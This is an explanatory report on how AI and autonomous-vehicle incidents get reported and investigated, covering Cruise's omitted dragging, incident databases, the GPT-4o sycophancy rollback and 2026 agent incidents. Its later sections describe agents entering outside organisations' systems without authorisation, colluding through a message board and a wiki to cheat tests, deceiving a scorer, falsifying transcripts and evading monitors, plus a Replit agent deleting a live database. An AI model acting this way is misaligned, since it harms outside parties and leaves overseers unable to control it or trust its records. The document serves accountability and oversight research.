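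### The Cruise report that left out the dragging

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, as it would after a minor accident. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

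Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. The crash order then in force required a report within a day, and Cruise filed one on time. That report described the collision but left out that the car had started moving again with the woman beneath it. A follow-up report ten days after the crash left this out too. Anyone who relied on these reports would have thought that a human driver had caused the crash and the driverless car had tried to avoid it. They would have had no reason to test what the car does after a collision, where the fault lay.

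Cruise also met regulators on October 3. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees had known of the dragging before the company met NHTSA that day. Cruise's representatives planned to rely on a video to show what had happened and did not mention the dragging. In some meetings, a poor internet connection kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only the part up to the first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The department received a copy on October 13.

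| Authority | Date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

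Cruise admitted in the agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The three financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits hurt the company far more. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

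In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to a collision. The recall came about five weeks after the crash and two weeks after the suspension, so the fault was quick to identify and correct once the missing fact was public.

The economic models of self-reporting explain this case poorly. The crash happened on a city street, the victim was alive, and Cruise held a video that regulators were certain to ask for, so discovery was almost certain. A company that behaved as the models assume would have reported everything. Quinn Emanuel instead blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators. Larger fines might not prevent that kind of failure. A rule that companies must submit the complete recording with the first report would have made it harder to omit the dragging, whatever the motive.

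NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report its number of vehicles and the miles they travelled. The general crash order does not require any company to report those figures.

### Why better monitoring can look like worse safety

Mileage would make the counts easier to interpret, but still not comparable between manufacturers. In the invented example below, two manufacturers' cars drive equally far with driver assistance on. Manufacturer A's system is twice as safe as Manufacturer B's, and its cars have good data links. Manufacturer B mostly waits for customers to call.

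| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 100 million | 100 million |
| Crashes | 50 | 100 |
| Share the manufacturer learns of | 90% | 10% |
| Reports | 45 | 10 |
| Reports per million miles | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Manufacturer A appears to be 4.5 times as dangerous, and dividing by mileage leaves the ratio unchanged. If B installed the same data links, its reports would rise from 10 to 90 with no increase in crashes. B would have met every deadline both before and after the change, because the duty to report begins only when a company has notice of a crash. This gives B a reason not to improve its monitoring, much as a duty to disclose can discourage a company from looking for faults.

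Fatal crashes allow a rough check for missing reports, because police and journalists usually learn of a death even if the car sends no data. Suppose both manufacturers report every death, and one crash in 25 is fatal. A then reports 2 deaths among 45 crashes, and B reports 4 among 10. B is more likely to be missing minor crashes than to have such severe ones. With so few deaths, this is weak evidence, but it would justify asking B how it finds out about crashes. NHTSA's report form already has a field for the source of the company's information.

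Such a check is rarely available for chatbots and other general-purpose AI systems, because even when someone dies, people may not connect the death to the chatbot. Like Tesla's four reports on poor visibility, developers' reports on these systems are more useful for learning how a fault occurs than for ranking companies by safety.

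## What press and user reports of AI incidents show and miss

No rule like the crash-reporting order covers chatbots, hiring software or most other AI systems, so the public record of their incidents comes mainly from journalists and users. Researchers rely heavily on two collections of such cases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. An evaluator looking for incidents to investigate would probably start there too.

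### How the two databases gather cases

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in an article they happened to read, though some use keyword alerts or translation software to look for cases. Human editors then decide whether the article describes an incident. By 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents.

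Because there are so few contributors, individual habits affect the record. For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) spoke to one prolific submitter, who stops looking for articles about an incident when new ones add nothing interesting or when they run out of time. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor guide to how much attention it received. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, possibly because a small team of editors submitted many of those articles.

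The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Between 10 and 30 events a day remain after this sorting (the OECD gives both figures). Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards on the monitor.

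The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Lawsuits and analysis often follow months after the harm, and articles published then are likely to become separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for the harmful conversations about suicide and self-harm described earlier and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. Of the AI Incident Database's twelve matching entries for that year, six described individual cases, three were safety tests and three combined many events into one story.

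An evaluator could therefore count three, six, twelve or 77 incidents from much the same news coverage.

### Harms that rarely become an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe a middle group of incidents that someone has detected but that are hard to attribute to AI or to disclose. Examples are bias that emerges through a lawsuit, problems that academics find in surveys, and terrorism cases that governments keep quiet. This group sits between the sudden, dramatic harms that both databases favour and the diffuse ones that hardly ever appear in them.

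Some well-documented harms still fit the format of an incident database badly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could not say exactly when the incident began or ended, or whether it was one incident or a separate one for each family. The database lists the scandal, which led the Dutch government to resign, under a single incident number, just as it does an offensive Facebook translation about the Thai king's birthday.

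Slow harms may produce no event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the example of growing dependence on an AI system. Every account in its data came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came directly from a child.

Journalists don't filter users' posts, but the posts have other biases. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched the social network X for signs of AI systems scheming, or covertly pursuing aims their users had not given them. It warns that confidentiality may prevent professional programmers from sharing transcripts, while less technical users may not recognise scheming when they see it. Such posts therefore come mostly from technically literate people who are free to talk and saw something dramatic.

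Press coverage also favours familiar companies. Allmendinger and colleagues note that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. They linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in their sample of US securities filers except Alphabet, though OpenAI's products are among the most widely used.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's coverage into 14 themes and finds that some now make up a smaller share than before. A theme's share can fall even when its number of incidents increases, if other themes grow faster.

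### A test against California's collision records

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check press-based records, because companies that test them in California must report every collision to the state. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the AI Incident Database. They had 75 incidents, drawn from 565 articles, and compared the two records over 85 months. (The paper dates this period from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.)

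They borrowed their method from epidemic monitoring, in which health officials often have to act on incomplete counts. Each month belongs to one of six phases:

- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion, without effective controls
- endemic and unmitigated, meaning persistently common
- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated

The researchers used a rule to assign each month a phase, based on how far its incident count was above or below average and whether the count was rising. They applied the rule separately to the database and to California's records. If press coverage tracked collisions, the two sets of phases should mostly match.

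The phases matched in 13 of the 85 months, or 15.3%. Given how often each phase occurred in each record, chance alone would have produced matches in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated, at 0.123. Allowing for slow press coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The researchers found three abrupt changes in the database and five in California's records, and only two coincided.

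The kappa of 0.062 is low partly because of the method. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the first phase. California had at least one collision every month, so its records were never in that phase and those 46 months could not match. Even perfect agreement in the other 39 would have given a kappa of only about 0.40. In those 39 months, the phases matched a third of the time, compared with about a fifth expected by chance. That agreement is still poor, but not as poor as the overall kappa suggests.

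The two records also cover different events. The database appears to include crashes of Teslas under human supervision and some crashes in other states, both of which California's testing records leave out. California's records include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. Even a database that captured every fatal crash and nothing else would probably fail this test. The result is good evidence that press-based counts can't substitute for collision counts, but it doesn't show how many serious crashes the press missed.

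Incident databases probably cover other kinds of AI less completely than they cover self-driving cars. Mengesha and colleagues put fatal self-driving crashes among the incidents most likely to enter a database. Nobody can check the coverage of hiring software or chatbots the same way, because there is no mandatory record of their incidents to compare against.

Reading the articles worked better than counting them. Abraham and colleagues identified two turning points from the database: Cruise's expansion in California, which they dated from a crash in June 2022, and its withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. The nearest changes in California's collision counts came in December 2021 and August 2023. However, the researchers read the articles themselves and already had the state's records, so a panel that had not seen those records might do worse.

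Press-based records can also generate press coverage. In 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Abraham and colleagues cite this as a sign that the public wants such judgements and that making them carries responsibility. The episode also resembles the feedback loop in policing, because an article based on the database could prompt more reporting of the same harm, which would then add more entries to the database.

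### How reports shape the content of tests

Incident reports can also shape tests, which is one purpose of *The Agent Incident Registry*. It draws on 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and news articles. Merging duplicates reduced 602 candidates to 487 records. The registry focuses mainly on the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action. Someone suffered real harm in 81 of these (24%).

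That percentage depends mostly on how the events became public:

| Type of disclosure | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability that a researcher or vendor disclosed | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

The first two types account for 78 of the 81 harmful events. If security researchers had published twice as many vulnerabilities, the share of records involving real harm would have fallen without any agent becoming safer. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records. None of those 75 involved real harm, and leaving them out raises the share from 24% to 31%.

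The same problem affects comparisons between agents. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants, which respond to a user's requests, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. That gap may reflect how the events were disclosed, since the first two types of disclosure make up 56% of the records on fully autonomous agents and only 8% of those on assistants. Within those two types, 30 of 33 events involving fully autonomous agents caused harm, as did 6 of 7 involving assistants. Autonomy may still make agents more harmful, but these records aren't enough to tell, partly because a mistake in ordinary use is less likely to become public if nobody gets hurt.

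The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. No attacker was involved. The full catalogue contains 92 failures of this kind, 87 of which caused real harm.

The InjecAgent tests could not have caught such a failure, because in all 1,054 cases an attacker hides an instruction in information that the agent retrieves through a tool. An agent could resist every attack and still delete a database on its own. To test for unprompted failures like this, evaluators would need to vary the agent's workload, permissions, the condition of the system it works on and what it must do after an error, without adding hostile instructions.

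But evaluators who copied the registry's proportions would also get the balance of tests wrong. Failures without an attacker make up 11% of the main population but 42% of its records with real harm. Vulnerability disclosures and demonstrations make up 72% of all 336 records because security researchers publish so much, so most test cases drawn at random would come from them. The compilers say that the number of records should not determine testing priorities.

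They still use the records to design new test scenarios. This is a sensible way to find kinds of failure that designers had not imagined, but it can't draw on failures that nobody published. The records also seldom explain why a safeguard worked or failed. In 390 of the 487, the sources gave no outcome for any safeguard.

### Who responds after an incident becomes public

Publicity doesn't reliably lead a company to explain what went wrong. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that its editors had tagged a response for only 48. The editors were looking for official statements volunteered by the developer or deployer, but 97% of the tagged articles did not contain one. Many quoted a company's answer to a journalist or described the reactions of victims and politicians. The few official statements promised improvement but did not explain what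 the company had learned.

Clear responsibility did not make a response more likely. One company was both developer and deployer in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes. After students at a New Jersey high school reportedly circulated fake nude images of classmates, parents, police and lawmakers all reacted, although investigators had not recovered any images. Public anger seems to have mattered more than whether anyone could identify a system to evaluate.

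With 48 incidents, these patterns are tentative. Editors began tagging responses only in 2023, and a company may investigate thoroughly without telling the press.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs that companies had done what regulation requires. They selected 480 incidents from the database and searched the articles for keywords about monitoring, reporting and withdrawal. For 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

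This does not mean that 77.1% of the companies broke the law. The Act's rules on high-risk systems applied to almost no one at the time. News articles also often omit a company's internal monitoring, and they would not mention a confidential report to a regulator.

Outsiders detected 95% of the incidents, but faults that companies find and fix quietly are unlikely to appear in a press-based database. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also report that 87.5% of the incidents companies detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with the Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the rest. This comparison is partly circular because their scoring counted how an incident came to light as evidence of monitoring.

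The figures on withdrawal are more relevant to an evaluator. In 57.5% of the incidents, the articles contained evidence that someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after harm and under outside pressure. The use of keywords may have inflated this figure. Even so, publicity may lead to a system's withdrawal more often than to a public explanation of the fault.

### The GPT-4o rollback

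Public complaints helped expose a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and users soon reported that the model flattered them and praised almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes it as supporting even delusions and destructive plans. Dai, Raji and colleagues add that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication.

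By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, or eagerness to please. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements and user trials looked good. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI used the same kind of rating to judge its trials. People often like agreeable answers, and this preference probably helped cause the sycophancy and could also have made the trial results look better.

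OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. The complaints therefore affected how later models would be tested, as well as what happened to this one. It is less clear how much the public posts contributed. Dai, Raji and colleagues credit them with alerting OpenAI, while the company mentions user feedback as one of several early signals.

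Examples of this fault were unusually easy to share. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that the fault seemed to affect all kinds of users and that examples could be funny or alarming. Anyone who saw a post could also check for the fault within a minute by asking their own chatbot a silly question.

Suppose instead that a fault had affected one user in 10,000. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in early 2025, so 30,000 people would have seen it. But most people who read a complaint and tried to reproduce the fault would have failed, and might have concluded that the user was wrong.

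Other faults, like the medical device's overestimates described earlier, don't show up in any single case, so nobody would have an example to post. Even with sycophancy, the users most at risk may have been the least likely to complain, because someone whose delusion the chatbot supported could have been pleased with the answer.

Gradual changes are also hard to capture in a post. The Reddit analysis described earlier could have flagged in October 2024 that use of ChatGPT for therapy was growing. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that one of its biggest lessons from the rollback was how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus.

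## The agent incidents of 2026: searches and outside investigations after a disclosure

In the agent incidents of 2026, AI agents got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission during tests and internal use. Unlike GPT-4o's flattering answers, which users could show one another, these incidents were visible to few people outside the AI companies as they happened.

These incidents are poor evidence of how often a released product would do the same. The developers had removed some of the safeguards in the public versions, and in most of the tests the models had been told to break into something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are better evidence of what happens after a disclosure, because one company's report led others to search their own records.

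### The search that followed OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI was slow to discover that its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, 2026, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitors raised an alert on July 19. Staff found evidence against the company's agents on July 20, and OpenAI said so publicly on July 21.

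In a letter to Anthropic, Representative Greg Casar (2026) cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had already seen its models communicating without authorisation in late May. Nobody escalated the observation, so it never led to an evaluation.

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of the runs, models had entered the systems of three organisations. The tests took place in environments run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

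Anthropic contacted the three organisations on July 27. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. Casar complained that nothing in the company's answers to Congress suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Its routine checks probably would have missed them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to check every run and something specific to look for.

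Anthropic's disclosure is also better evidence of candour than OpenAI's, which concerned a breach that the victim had already announced. The organisations Anthropic reached did not know about the incidents, so the company might have been able to stay silent. It could not count on the incidents staying hidden, because Irregular also tested other developers' models and might have found the same misconfiguration there. OpenAI's announcement had also made discovery more likely, as a rival's disclosure does in the economic models of self-reporting. The case therefore doesn't show that Anthropic would have reported the incidents without OpenAI's announcement.

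### The transcripts that the first search missed

Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. To work quickly, the company had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI model decides where to look. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, which was going to investigate the incidents. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

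Preparing records for METR exposed a fault in Anthropic's own search before METR had begun its investigation. On September 2, Casar was still asking whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, the company disclosed a fourth.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. The larger set included training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

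Finding the four known incidents again was a sensible but weak check of the scan. A scan that catches only 70% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Anthropic also knew about the four before it ran the wider scan, and all came from tests built by the same partner, so the scan might be worse at finding incidents that looked different.

Using Claude as the reviewer added another risk, because an AI reviewer can adopt the mistaken view of the model it is checking. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Some were new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and these would have missed the most worrying incident because the reasoning led them to treat the systems under attack as simulated. The reviewer in the wider search did flag that incident.

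### From a faulty test to a faulty model

On July 30, Anthropic mainly blamed the way the tests had been set up, describing the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By August 31 it was also blaming the models, and on September 9 it concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that the systems were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm.

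The July account relied on the models' written reasoning, which regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. For the September account, researchers also used resampling, in which they restarted a model from a point in the recorded run, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently.

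| Model | Anthropic's account on July 30 | Anthropic's account on September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Believed it was in a simulation | Behaved much the same when researchers made the systems look more real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Stopped once it recognised that its target was real | Stopped in the original run, but continued the attack in most reruns |
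| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised real systems and continued | Attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised it |

The correction about the research model shows the risk of judging a model from one run. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that its most recent model was the one that stopped, but the reruns suggested that this was partly luck.

The new explanation required different tests. Because the models' behaviour was at fault as well as the open connection, Anthropic had to find out what the models do when containment fails, and to include newer models that had not been involved. Closing the connection and checking the other test environments would have been enough if the connection had been the only problem.

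It built exercises that recreated parts of the incidents, including one whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic replicated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so it is hard to tell what they would do to a real system.

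Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted any of this. None of its cybersecurity exercises had given a model both mixed signals about what was real and a task with no permitted solution. The incidents led the company to add such tests, much as complaints about GPT-4o led OpenAI to test for sycophancy.

Anthropic looked for a cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training but found no single root cause. In a related experiment, it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model misbehaved more severely than any of the public models Anthropic tested. Flawed training can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but the experiment can't establish that it did so in Mythos 5.

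Anthropic also found that its automated monitors had flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. OpenAI had likewise detected a problem in May and not acted on it.

Some remedies still followed from the July explanation. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models until partners adopted new practices. Those partners should now verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, state what is off limits and monitor runs as they happen.

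### What other developers and testers reported

Meta's case became public in early August. The technology publication The Information described the incident before Meta confirmed it, according to a report in Shepparton News. Meta said that Irregular had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

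Anthropic's and Meta's incidents seem to involve the same fault at one supplier. An evaluator who treated the two companies' reports as independent evidence of poor containment would count that fault twice.

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. In this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration can't explain what it did. The incident therefore supports Anthropic's later account of Mythos 5 over its first one, although Anthropic has yet to publish the separate assessment it promised.

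METR (2026) also searched its own evaluations and wrote in late August that, after an initial scan, it had no evidence of agents hacking anyone else. That statement is still more informative than a company's silence, because a silent company may never have searched.

OpenAI did not publicly disclose another incident, in which its agents spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff and argued that the industry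 has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so OpenAI may have told a regulator before it told the public. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said it had refused to answer. Ryan's account fits the earlier point that admitting some incidents is weak evidence of having admitted all of them.

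In September, Anthropic announced that it would set up a regular process, with clear criteria, for publishing what it learned about its models' behaviour. In October, it disclosed two more cases, the visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip dated from July, but Anthropic detected it only after publishing the results of the 481-million-transcript search. A different kind of incident had prompted that search, which may not have covered this activity or may have missed the tip because it targeted something else.

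### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation so far took place at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

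On July 29 they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had requested the last question.

OpenAI also set the period for the investigation, from June 26 to July 13. Almost all the records the investigators read came from July 7 or later. This left out the unauthorised communication that had begun in May and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. The company's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope.

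The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time, which changed what they could find out. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way contains few agents that knew about the attack and stayed out of it, so the investigators couldn't use it to work out what share of agents joined.

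For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the agents' main message board, regardless of what else they had done. Some of these were already in the first set, so the total came to about 1,300. The investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Until the third visit, they had made the basic mistake of taking an important agent's name for the name of a stage in one of the agents' projects.

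To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. This is a good check because it compares two records of the same events. But OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for use of the board, so an agent that took part without using it could be missing from both. The investigators found some communication elsewhere, though they judged it a small minority.

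The investigation corrected early accounts that had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that the attack was mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat. Evaluators can address this by checking before a test that its tasks can be solved, and Anthropic's new rules for partners include this check.

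### Limits on the evidence

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators could read what the agents had written but could not rerun the agents under changed conditions.

This gap is serious because Anthropic's first account also relied on the models' written reasoning, and the company revised it partly because of resampling. The findings about what OpenAI's agents did are more reliable, because messages and actions leave records. The findings about why they did it might change if someone could rerun the model.

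Even the records of actions were not entirely reliable, because the agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. Every falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The three investigators also had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages. Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

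A model from another developer would have had less in common with the agents under investigation, though it might have made as many mistakes. A larger human team could have checked more of the work. The investigators maintain they could not have completed a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

The investigators also used about $400,000 in computing credits for six days' work on part of one incident. OpenAI provided the credits free. Their value was equal to 4% of the US AI Safety Institute's budget for fiscal year 2024.

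### How far the investigation met METR's own standard

On July 28, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR had published a list of questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

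| What METR proposed | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Establish which models were involved and how their reasoning developed | In scope |
| Find out whether agents deceived people or worked together | In scope |
| Find out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern | Out of scope |
| Find out whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| Trace the behaviour to its origins in training | Out of scope |
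| Judge whether the planned remedies would work | Out of scope |
| Run the models involved | No access to the main model |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, with slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main board |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |

The narrow investigation at OpenAI mostly covered what had happened. It left out why the models were inclined to do it and whether they would do it again, which an evaluator needs to know to decide whether a model is safe to use. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

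OpenAI covered some of the remaining subjects itself in the 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day as the outside investigators' 91 pages. OpenAI says in the report that it engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify improvements. METR and Redwood did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. The public therefore had only the word of OpenAI and its advisers about whether the remedies would work.

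A separate project later filled part of this gap. In October, METR published results from a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. During the test, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood found several new weaknesses in the system.

### The dispute over independence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' public report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report to the company, and they paraphrased some of the others. They also edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's suggestions. The investigators stated that, apart from redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

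Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, objected to METR's relationship with OpenAI, since METR needs the company's permission for future work and so has a reason not to offend it. He wanted dozens of investigators from organisations without such ties, with as much time and access as they needed.

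The investigators partly conceded this in a footnote. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they had worried their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

They also argued for the arrangement. They arrived while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, so they could question the staff collecting the evidence and request more evidence. OpenAI gave them unedited transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and supplied broader data after they criticised the data they had. They called this an "excellent precedent". Their report also gave the public details that OpenAI's did not. Forlini noted that the company's report contained none of the messages between agents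 that its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier.

The investigators' findings seem trustworthy on the questions they were allowed to answer, because the investigators described their errors and doubts at length and much of what they published was embarrassing for OpenAI. The critics' case is stronger on the questions that OpenAI excluded. A company that chooses the questions and the dates can keep the most damaging subjects out of the report even when outsiders answer honestly.

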